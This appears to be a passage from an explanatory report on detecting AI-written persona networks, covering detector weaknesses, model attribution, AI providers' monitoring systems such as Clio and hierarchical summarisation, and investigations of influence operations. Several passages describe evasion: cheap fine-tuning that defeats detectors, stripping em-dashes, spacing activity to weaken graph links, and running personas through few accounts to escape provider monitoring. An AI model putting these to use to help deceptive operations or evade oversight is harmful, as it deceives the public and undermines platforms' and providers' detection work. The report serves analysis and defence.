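Yang and Menczer found that a detector OpenAI offered at the time performed much worse on ordinary Twitter accounts than on a test set. They ran each account's tweets through the detector and averaged the scores. On a test set with equal numbers of fox8 bots and human accounts, the best cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.84. When they applied the same cut-off to 1,986 ordinary accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave both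 "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60 out of 100.

Detectors have improved since then, but operators can also make their models harder to detect. Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts on 11 divisive topics, including abortion and Brexit. Under ideal conditions, a classifier trained on examples from the same model identified posts from unmodified models with up to 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 800 or 2,000 real tweets, which took between ten minutes and three hours and cost between three cents and $26. Fine-tuning removed many of the signs of AI writing. For example, unmodified GPT-4o wrote longer posts than people did and used far more emojis, but both differences almost vanished after fine-tuning.

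Detection accuracy dropped significantly on posts from fine-tuned models, even for classifiers trained on those models' posts, and ready-made detectors did especially poorly. Human readers were only 54% accurate on tweets from fine-tuned GPT-4o. An operator can fine-tune a model this way without special knowledge of detectors, using only a sample of the tweets that the personas should resemble.

### Why other languages cause trouble

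According to *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), Binoculars and a similar method, Fast-DetectGPT, largely fail on text in scripts such as Chinese, Arabic and Cyrillic. The models behind them split these scripts into smaller fragments, which makes their probabilities less stable. The paper's own method compares how predictable a text is before and after shuffling. Across 18 languages, it missed an average of 8.7% of machine-generated texts and raised almost no false alarms.

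Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five English-trained detectors on Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT's release. The worst detector flagged 81.4% of these human-written passages as AI. If 5% of the texts it checked were machine-written, 97% of those it flagged would be human-written. With thresholds raised to cut false alarms to around 1%, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written texts.

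Training on Kazakh helped a lot, but short texts remained a problem. One classifier almost always scored machine text higher than human text, yet at its default threshold it wrongly flagged 7.6% of full human passages and 24.4% of those cut to 50 words. This was partly because the machine texts in its training data tended to be shorter than the human ones, so it associated short text with AI. A 280-character post in English holds about 50 words.

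Results for European social media are better. *CEAID* (2025) reports that a detector trained on several Central European languages achieved AUCs mostly above 0.92 on social media posts. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), three existing detectors caught an average of about three-quarters of AI posts tailored to particular groups and platforms, ranging from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian. These percentages don't measure how many genuine posts the detectors flagged, which matters just as much to their usefulness on a real platform.

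### Which model wrote it?

Models also differ in how they write. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

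Much of the difference lies in the choice of words. ChatGPT was fond of "certainly" and "such as", for instance, while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". The researchers changed the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| With the words also in random order | 88.9% |
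| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The results for paraphrases and translations show that a model's habits extend beyond wording to the content of its text. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites other research that also traced paraphrased or translated text to its source model.

These figures are for chatbot answers, which give the classifier far more text than most social media posts do. Accuracy rose with text length and levelled off at around 256 word fragments. It was also lower for closely related models. The classifier distinguished between four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

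The classifier can also attribute text only to models represented in its training data. When Sun and colleagues trained it without Grok and then tested it on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. An investigator could easily misattribute posts from an unfamiliar open-weight model in the same way.

### A shared model is not a shared operator

Knowing which model wrote a post doesn't identify the operator, because millions of people use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 of the accounts discussing an election write with ChatGPT, and 100 of those are personas run by one operator. A perfect classifier would pick out exactly those 10,000 accounts, but it couldn't separate the 100 personas from the other 9,900 accounts, which might belong to students, people writing in a second language, or operators of unrelated networks.

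Prompts are the main thing that distinguishes one customer of a model from another, and posts reveal them only indirectly. The settings that control how randomly a model picks its words leave almost no trace. When Sun and colleagues used a classifier to tell apart answers that one model produced with different methods of picking words, it was right at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

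Posts from a privately fine-tuned model might be easier to trace to a common source, since only one operator uses it. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on answers from two different models, and could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. So fine-tuning could make a persona's posts look more human while giving the whole network a recognisable style. But the researchers had thousands of labelled answers from each copy, while an investigator would first need enough posts known to come from the operator. A model trained on ordinary tweets might also have a much less distinctive style.

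### Attempts to disguise AI writing

Operators know that some readers look for signs of AI, especially em-dashes. OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that the company named partly after the em-dashes in its posts. Other operations have tried to remove them. In OpenAI's February 2026 cases, a network defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina published an article almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but without the em-dashes. The user behind No Bell, a probably Russian operation that placed articles on African news sites, sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes and write like a human journalist.

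In at least one case, removing em-dashes from AI-written text left it garbled. ChatGPT had written an article with em-dashes, including one after the word "ceasefire", and someone removed them before a Ghanaian website published it. OpenAI could see what had happened because it had the original, but readers without it could still have noticed that something was wrong with the sentence.

Removing em-dashes may fool a reader who is looking for them, but it probably does little against a trained classifier. When Sun and colleagues removed all punctuation and formatting, classification accuracy fell by only two percentage points. Fine-tuning disguises the source much better because it also changes word choice.

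The Nine–emdash Line personas would have been detected even if their posts had been better written. OpenAI said they were easy to identify because they reused hashtags, images and videos from earlier operations and had stock profile photos or default usernames.

### Combining wording with the account graph

Some detectors use both wording and behaviour, since each misses things. FraudSquad, which Liu and colleagues developed to find fake product reviews, treats each review as a point in a graph. It joins two reviews if they have the same author, give the same product the same star rating, or were posted about the same product in the same month. A language model converts each review's text into an embedding. The system then combines this with the embeddings of the joined reviews, giving more weight to the most relevant ones, and estimates the probability that the review is spam. A review with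 unremarkable wording may therefore look suspicious because of the reviews it is joined to.

The researchers tested FraudSquad on Amazon reviews from 2022. In each of three tests, they added about 2,500 fake reviews written by a different model. They simulated an operator who had taken over active customers' accounts and used each to post two fake reviews. FraudSquad learned from labels on only 1% of the reviews. It caught 96% to 99% of the fakes, and 89% to 92% of the reviews it flagged were fake. A detector that read only the text caught 56% to 58% of the fakes, and 48% to 76% of the reviews it flagged were fake.

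That text-only detector was a simpler model, so the gap overstates what the graph adds. A fairer comparison uses FraudSquad's own embeddings without the graph. These already worked reasonably well, and adding the graph improved results on every dataset. The gain was largest for spam written by people, where the text had fewer signs of AI.

The simulation made the task easier in two ways. Every fake review gave five stars and appeared within five days of the product's first genuine review, so the graph linked most fakes for the same product to one another. Nearly all the genuine reviews also predated ChatGPT's release, so the system could succeed partly by learning to recognise AI text, and it might then flag an honest customer who had used a model to write a review. When tested on human-written Yelp reviews, using Yelp's own spam labels, only 34% of the system's flags were correct and it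 caught 38% of the spam.

As with SynchroTrap, an operator could weaken the links by spreading out the accounts' activity. Here, the operator could post reviews months apart and vary the star ratings, but the product's rating would then improve more slowly.

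## What can an AI provider see that a platform cannot?

Unlike anyone reading a post, the AI provider can see which customer asked for the text, and customers sometimes ask for text for several personas in one request. One scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, sent Americans text messages inviting them to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence and experience. The messages came from separate accounts on WhatsApp, but OpenAI could see the whole conversation together because the scammers had used ChatGPT to translate it from Chinese in a single block.

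Influence operations stage conversations in the same way. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a Chinese network in which one account posted a comment and several others replied. On one TikTok post, ChatGPT had written the channel's name, the video's subtitles and every visible comment.

An AI provider can link personas even when they disagree with each other. An operator in the Nine–emdash Line network posted criticism of Hong Kong's democracy activists, then had ChatGPT write a reply defending them for another account to post. OpenAI found that all the engagement with the original tweets came from the network's own accounts. Another Chinese operation, Uncle Spam, wrote posts both for and against US tariffs, according to OpenAI. A method that looks for similar opinions would tend to put such accounts in opposing camps, but the provider has both sides in the same set of customer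 records.

### What each signal proves

An AI provider can easily notice when a user writes prompts in one language and requests posts in another. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments in which supposed Americans complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. By itself, such a mismatch only suggests which language the user finds easiest, and people have many honest reasons to translate. It is more suspicious if the user also wants to hide their language background. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators told ChatGPT to conceal any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

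Working hours are weaker evidence. One group of users drafted emails to US officials and policy analysts on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. They were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, but Hong Kong is in the same time zone, so this was consistent with their story. However, they wrote in the Simplified characters typical of the mainland rather than the Traditional ones typical of Hong Kong, and OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland.

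Requests for short comments in bulk suggest that the customer needs text for many posts. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) traced one operation that relied on such requests to a marketing company in the Philippines. The company had ChatGPT analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies, then write large numbers of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from five channels that the operation also ran. An honest agency might order fifty captions for a client's own page, so an investigator can tell that a bulk request was deceptive only after learning where the text was posted.

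The team behind the data-centre comments also posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, to encourage a YouTuber to criticise the United States. OpenAI found that the team had asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and had used ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets. Novelists and game designers also need descriptions of invented people, but the team's other requests make an innocent explanation unlikely.

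Account details can connect a customer to activity elsewhere. In one hacking case, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That is strong evidence unless someone had stolen the email account. Internet addresses are less useful when operators connect through virtual private networks, which can give many strangers the same address. Timing may also show that several accounts belong to one team. Many accounts in a Korean-language group that worked on malware were active only in narrow periods, and each account in the group seemed to have its own technical task. OpenAI noted similarities to North Korean operations but said it could not independently determine who ran the accounts.

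The most revealing thing an AI provider can see is an operation's internal paperwork. The Sneer Review users drafted a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that the Russians behind the fake Latin American research centre mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that this shortcut "helped get them caught". The reports discussed staff pay, hiring and firing, which is more direct evidence of who ran the centre than anything on its public website. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report, these details led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the centre and weren't just working for it or monitoring it.

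Staff also write such reports to impress their bosses. CNA reported that the same Russians asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, and that OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. A work report is therefore good evidence that the user belongs to an operation, but much weaker evidence of what the operation achieved.

An AI provider can discover an operation through the paperwork its operators ask a model to edit, even if the model wrote none of the operation's posts. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which revealed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI traced posts through the hashtag in the report, and they did not appear to come from its models.

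### How providers find the relevant conversations

No provider could have people read every conversation, so providers usually sort them first with a classifier, software that scores each prompt or answer for signs of a known harm. Classifiers work poorly on persona networks because most of the individual requests are ordinary. A request to translate a paragraph or fix some code may come from an operation or from someone doing their job. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges.

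*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for these patterns. The researchers developed the method for a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and only the customer's other requests would show which.

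Hierarchical summarisation has two stages. A model first summarises each exchange, cutting what can be hundreds of thousands of word fragments to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and any real-world results. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then use them together to report on how the customer uses the service. The report rates the potential harm and cites representative exchanges. If a human reviewer agrees that the report looks suspicious, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample can help reveal whether the model cited only exchanges that fit a mistaken conclusion.

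Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for assessing harm. The system also flagged some harms not listed in its instructions, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. These results don't show what share of persona networks the system would catch. Apart from deliberate tests, the worst misuse that Sumers and colleagues reported was a limited amount of advertising spam.

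Anthropic's other system, Clio, looks for patterns across customers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain that a model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio turns one of these descriptions into an embedding, then groups similar conversations by a standard method called k-means. The method places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, and moves the centres to make this total as small as possible:

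total = the sum of ‖x − c‖² for all conversations

Here x is a conversation's embedding and c is the centre nearest to it. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore without knowing in advance what kind of abuse they are looking for.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines.

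To protect privacy, Clio discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep. If an operator runs a hundred personas through one account, Clio may discard the whole group because it comes from a single account, but a summary of that account could reveal all of them. If each persona has its own account, Clio has a better chance of grouping them, though every account may look harmless by itself. An operator with five fairly quiet accounts might escape both Clio and the account summaries. Finding those accounts could take a shared email address or a tip from outside.

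Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that the two systems and classifiers helped investigators find and ban the accounts it describes, including those behind the service with more than 100 political personas. The systems have probably changed since then, as Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had used what it learned from each new case to strengthen its safeguards. It still relied on a team of human investigators.

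Some investigations begin with leads from another company, as when Meta supplied them for Uncle Spam and for No Bell, the operation that placed articles on African news sites. However a case starts, investigators eventually have to find out what happened to the generated text, often by searching for it in public posts.

### Fish Food: one prompt, six accounts

Fish Food shows that searching social media for text a model generated can link accounts to a network even when they declare no connection to it. OpenAI found a group of ChatGPT accounts that supplied material to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in several languages. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's own name. The main user also generated batches of English comments, and investigators found exact copies of many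 of them on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

One of these batches was the set of seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each on a different account. Investigators didn't find the seventh, which may have been deleted, reworded or never posted.

Coincidence can't plausibly explain the matches. If a model writes a 20-word tweet with an average surprise of 2 per word, on the measure AI-text detectors use, the chance of another request producing exactly the same tweet is e^−40, or about 4 in a billion billion. But a five-word comment with an average surprise of 1 would recur about once in 150 attempts, so a single match to one of High Five's shorter comments would prove little. Six longer matches from one batch are compelling evidence that all six texts came from the same ChatGPT request.

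But accounts that post tweets from the same prompt may not have the same operator. The person who wrote the prompt could have controlled all six accounts, or could have sent the tweets to six account owners who were paid to post them or who simply supported Russia. Strangers could also have copied the tweets from a public channel where someone had shared the batch. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material that its models hadn't written.

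The same user also had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts and providing a network of amplifiers. The list makes paid or managed posting plausible, but it doesn't show who ran these six accounts. An investigator would need evidence such as shared logins, which X might have, or messages between the people involved.

The matching Telegram posts provide slightly more evidence of coordination. Four channels posted texts from one batch, and two of the posts quoted two of the others. In another case, the user gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet researchers have connected to Rybar, and asked for comments on it. Three channels posted three of the comments, each with a link to the article. A coordination graph might have joined these channels because they shared the link, but it couldn't have shown that one prompt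 produced all three comments.

The batch also allows a rough comparison of audiences, since one prompt produced all the tweets. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57, a ratio of about 2,600 to one. The first tweet's account had only about 725 times as many followers as the second's, so follower numbers explain much of the gap but not all of it. The larger account received roughly one view for every four followers, while the smaller account received one for every 15. The topic of each tweet, its timing or X's recommendations might explain the rest of the gap.

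### Trolling Stone: the operation's own instructions

OpenAI learned more about who was directing whom from the network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. It named the network Trolling Stone because the accounts attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". The ChatGPT users were in several countries, very likely including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. The user in Pakistan prompted in English and the others mainly in Russian, but their posts and articles appeared in Argentine Spanish.

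The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that someone had sent them. The instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day and for the user to send daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate a second set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. These covered how many posts were expected each day and how to make the fake accounts look convincing.

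The two requests connect people who worked in different countries and languages. They also suggest that the Russian speakers were giving orders to the team in Pakistan, which OpenAI linked to a business that runs such campaigns for hire. Public posts alone probably wouldn't reveal that relationship. Platforms could also look for signs of the quota. If the staff followed it, accounts posting about Rudnev should have had similar daily totals, but the instructions don't prove that anyone met it.

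Facebook's public information supported this account of the network. Six pages posing as Argentine news outlets had all registered on 14 or 15 October 2025. Four displayed their managers' locations, which were Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. One of the pages had claimed an editorial address in Argentina.

The provider's records also showed that a supposedly independent source belonged to the operation. Comments attacking *Rolling Stone* cited an article, published under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, that claimed to refute the magazine's reporting. A Russian-speaking member of the network had edited the article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared. To readers, the journalist and several members of the public would have seemed to reach the same conclusion independently.

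The operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles.

### Where the provider's view ends

Each provider sees only what customers do on its own services. OpenAI discovered that an operation exposed by Anthropic had the same operator as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before, but it could make the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Another Russian operation, Stop News, used ChatGPT to write prompts for video-making models, and OpenAI couldn't determine which company's model had made the videos. The user behind the Takaichi report described teams running open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider could see the activity.

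A customer who uses ChatGPT every day may still do most of the work elsewhere. The Russian campaign that hid its linguistic clues was promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute, but not the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Investigators found the institute through the prompts, but they had to examine its website to learn what it was.

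Some accounts in a network may never post the provider's text. In late 2025, a group of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted anything written by ChatGPT. OpenAI said they were likely connected to one of its Chinese cases because they repeatedly amplified accounts that had posted ChatGPT's text. Members of both groups had also quoted the same tweet within a few hours of each other, and every account quoting it looked fake. Platforms and outside researchers use this kind of evidence too.

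The provider also may not know whether anyone used an answer. For example, OpenAI could read the emails drafted for the supposed Hong Kong consultancy, but it couldn't tell whether the users had sent them.

Providers are most likely to catch operators who use a hosted model for both their posts and their office work. An operator who only asks for occasional translations leaves much less evidence. The published cases are therefore probably unrepresentative, and may make operators look more careless than they usually are.

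### The dispute over reading private conversations

Providers have to analyse conversations that customers expect to be private to find these networks. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people share sensitive personal and business information with Claude. They argue that Clio reduces the intrusion because analysts see summaries of large groups of conversations rather than individual ones. A model removes private details at several stages, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the groups that reached analysts.

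Supporters of monitoring can also point out that some evidence exists only in an AI provider's records. Facebook could see where Trolling Stone's pages were managed from, but it could not see the instructions in the users' prompts. If investigators had been unable to examine ChatGPT's records, the network might have looked like a handful of unpopular news pages and some angry commenters.

One objection to Clio is that its privacy protections lack a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a system's output. Tamkin and colleagues say that such guarantees are difficult to apply to detailed written summaries, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards and test the result. Tests can miss an attack that nobody tried. The rule against small groups counts accounts rather than people, so someone with enough fake accounts could in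 principle make a small group look large.

Another objection is that legitimate users could attract suspicion. A Chinese dissident in exile might write prompts in Chinese, ask for posts in English, connect through a virtual private network and want the text to give no hint of who wrote it. All of these signals also appear in the influence operations that OpenAI has banned. The main difference is that the dissident speaks for one real person, which a provider may be unable to confirm without reading much more. A government could also try to make a provider search for its critics, and there is interest in tools for this kind of monitoring. OpenAI banned a user who wanted help promoting a system that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client in China.

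Hierarchical summarisation is more intrusive than Clio because it reports on individual customers. Sumers and colleagues recognise that human review of unflagged conversations would raise privacy concerns. Their system lets people read only suspicious cases and restricts access to the summaries as tightly as access to the original text. These limits may satisfy someone who objects mainly to strangers reading their conversations, but they won't satisfy someone who objects to the company compiling a report on how they use the service, since the system has to write that report before it can decide whether the customer looks suspicious.

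The choice between protecting privacy and detecting a network is hardest to avoid when the whole network runs through one account. Clio's minimum group size, which protects the privacy of a person whose conversations are unlike anyone else's, also hides a lone operator with a hundred personas. To find that operator, the provider has to examine a single customer's conversations.

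## How does one lead become a mapped network and an attribution?

An investigation into a persona network usually starts with a small lead, such as a web address or a tip about one customer. Investigators look for accounts that have something in common with that lead, then repeat the search from each account they find. Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who runs the network. It needs further evidence and is often too general to name anyone.

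### Accounts, operators and sponsors

A report on a network may claim that the accounts are linked, that a particular operator runs them, or that a particular state or client directs or pays the operator. Matching posts, shared logins or a coordination graph can show that accounts are linked without revealing who runs them. To name the operator, investigators need evidence that leads to a person or organisation, such as an internal report or a payment. To name the state or client, they need evidence of who gave the orders or paid, which may exist only in a contract or a private conversation.

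In August 2026, Meta reported removing 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts that it linked to individuals in Israel. The network published partisan content in Togo and Gabon, criticised the governments of Iran and Angola, and attacked candidates in French municipal elections. Meta concluded that the network was probably a business working for several clients, but did not name the clients.

Whoever benefits from a network is not necessarily paying for it. Meta removed 88 accounts from a network that promoted support for Ukraine's military and attacked politicians seen as pro-Russian. It found links to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria but did not attribute the network to Ukraine's government.

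Links between networks can mislead too, because separate operators may buy services from the same supplier. Doppelganger, which Meta calls Russia's most persistent covert influence operation, used the same contractor as a network run by ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. The contractor alone might have shown only that both had hired the same firm, but Meta had other reasons to connect them, including similar techniques for redirecting web links.

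Companies sometimes differ in how specifically they attribute the same operation. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) listed the affiliation of the Iranian actor Storm-1660 as unknown, but noted that Meta attributed it to a named Iranian IT company.

### How to read the confidence wording

Small differences in wording can change what an attribution claims. The examples below come from Meta's August 2026 report, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub.

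| Wording | Network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "links to actors in Iran" (Meta) | 35 accounts, many posing as Americans | Who the actors are, and whether the state is involved |
| "links to a Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria" (Meta) | The pro-Ukrainian network | Whether anyone else directed or paid for the work |
| "consistent with an operation run by a marketing company" (OpenAI) | Stop News, a Russian operation | Which company, and who its client was |
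| "operated by or on behalf of" Iran's Revolutionary Guards (Clemson) | More than 80 X accounts | Whether the Guards did the work or hired someone |

Many attributions are mainly about geography. When OpenAI writes that accounts "very likely originated in Russia", it gives the probable location of the users, who could work for a ministry, a company or themselves. Meta's running totals (53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China) also count networks by geographic source, not by whether a government ran them.

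OpenAI uses "very likely" for stronger judgements than "likely". In its February 2026 report, it said parts of Trolling Stone, the network defending an alleged cult leader, very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and further activity likely came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. Facebook's public information independently showed page managers in the first three countries, which may explain the difference in confidence.

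### STORM-2035: from websites to social media accounts

In the 2024 case to which Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta each contributed findings, the lead was four websites posing as news outlets. Microsoft named three: Nio Thinker, which mocked Donald Trump for a liberal audience; Savannah Time, which claimed to be a conservative local paper; and EvenPolitics, which had been publishing since at least 2022. The pages' source code and text suggested that the operators used AI tools to rephrase stolen articles. Microsoft had not yet seen significant promotion of the sites on social media.

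A week later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) listed five websites, a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. The prompts connected them, since the same group of customers had requested both the long articles and the short comments. Without the prompts, the link would have been hard to see, because some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives, while the Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024).

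This was the account that Meta linked to the 2021 Iranian campaign. OpenAI's case study dates Meta's disruption of the earlier network to December 2022, but this appears to be a mistake, since Arab News' *Meta removes Iran-based fake accounts targeting Instagram users in Scotland* (2022) reported the removal in January 2022. Meta did not explain how it had made the link in its brief statement to Axios for *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024). A platform can compare an account with its records of networks it has already removed, which an AI provider cannot do.

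Investigators kept expanding their map of the network. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account that wrote French text for a STORM-2035 website and English articles for a website linked to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian operation that Reuters had exposed in 2018. Analysts had previously treated the two operations as separate. The operator seems to have reworded the text before publishing it, so OpenAI used its models to compare the meaning of the generated and published versions and concluded that one was very probably a rewrite of the other.

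OpenAI described this only as a potential relationship, "at least on the operator level". That caution was sensible, because one freelancer could write for two otherwise unconnected organisations. Some of the five accounts were used more often to get ChatGPT's help with materials for teaching English and Spanish than with propaganda, which fits someone who writes propaganda on the side.

Later reports linked more activity to STORM-2035. SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks* reported that Meta had tied it to a network of fake female journalists aimed at Azerbaijan and Turkey. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes users who prompted in Persian and again produced batches of comments for X. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026) examines accounts posing as young people from Northern Ireland, four of which OpenAI and Clemson placed in the same operation.

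Claims about the sponsor also became more specific. Microsoft had called STORM-2035 an Iranian network, but O'Connor describes it as affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards. By contrast, OpenAI called the operation Iranian in 2024 but only "likely" linked to Iran in its 2025 case study. How certain the attribution seems can therefore depend on which report someone reads.

### No Bell: a scholar with 53 articles

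A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a single ChatGPT account that probably belonged to someone in Russia. The user wrote articles and posts about African politics, including one arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the argument was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, which inspired the operation's name, No Bell.

The user mostly wrote prompts in English, but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and edits attributed to a manager. These are good evidence that the user worked for an organisation, but they don't identify the organisation or its client.

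Investigators followed the text to Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola, and to articles on established African news websites. Many of the articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the university's library and found no record of him. Godsin's photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site for lawyers.

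A missing library record alone might be an error, but together with a copied photograph, it strongly suggests that Godsin was invented. This evidence doesn't implicate the student in the photograph, since anyone could have copied it.

Once investigators had Godsin's name, they could search beyond ChatGPT's output, and they found it on 53 articles. Another model or a human may have written some of them, so the count measures the persona's published output rather than ChatGPT's share of it. A byline is also a weaker link than a long passage of matching text, because anyone could put Godsin's name on an article, although few unconnected people would have a reason to.

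The operation's social media presence was small. One Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. OpenAI still placed No Bell at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale because established news sites had published the articles.

### Tech and Tariffs: how much does a shared quotation prove?

The Chinese case Tech and Tariffs involved two groups of X accounts. The first criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and the second made the false claims about compromised ChatGPT data. No prompts connected the two groups, so OpenAI had to rely on the accounts' public activity.

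Accounts in the second group amplified those in the first, for example by reposting a ChatGPT-written claim that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. A repost is usually weak evidence that two accounts are connected. It is stronger evidence here because most of the operation's posts drew little or no engagement, and strangers are unlikely to keep finding and promoting accounts that almost everyone else ignores.

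The more tweets both groups could have chosen from, the more surprising it is that they quoted the same stranger's tweet within hours. Suppose each group quoted 20 different tweets that day. If both picked at random from 100,000 tweets, the chance of at least one match would be about 0.4%, compared with about 33% if they picked from the 1,000 most prominent.

OpenAI reduced this problem by checking that everyone who had quoted the tweet looked fake. A prominent tweet would normally attract some genuine users too. The accounts were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted little. Those features alone would be weak evidence, because genuine newcomers also have new accounts and few followers. But X appears to have suspended all the accounts independently of OpenAI's investigation, which supports the judgement that they were fake.

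OpenAI did not give the number of accounts in either group or the number of tweets it compared. This matters because an investigator who searches enough activity will eventually find a coincidence. The company also had a stake in the case, since the second group was attacking its reputation.

Together, the reposts and the quotation make it likely that the groups were connected. They are weaker evidence of a single operator, because two operators could have hired the same supplier of fake accounts. They provide almost no evidence about a sponsor. That evidence comes from the prompts, which used vocabulary typical of China's public security system. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. But OpenAI said it could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

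OpenAI rejected a weaker link in the same report. One account had shared images of the Philippine president that also appeared in the Nine–emdash Line operation, but the company called this "insufficient" to establish a connection, presumably because anyone can copy an image.

### The International Burke Institute: from posts to a fake think tank

In August 2026, OpenAI traced social media posts by users in Russia to the International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community in Israel whose website consisted mostly of copied work. Some of the posts appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others on accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people.

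The prompts also exposed channels that did not carry the institute's name. OpenAI found that one user wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another user designed logos for a dozen channels aimed at five countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts had.

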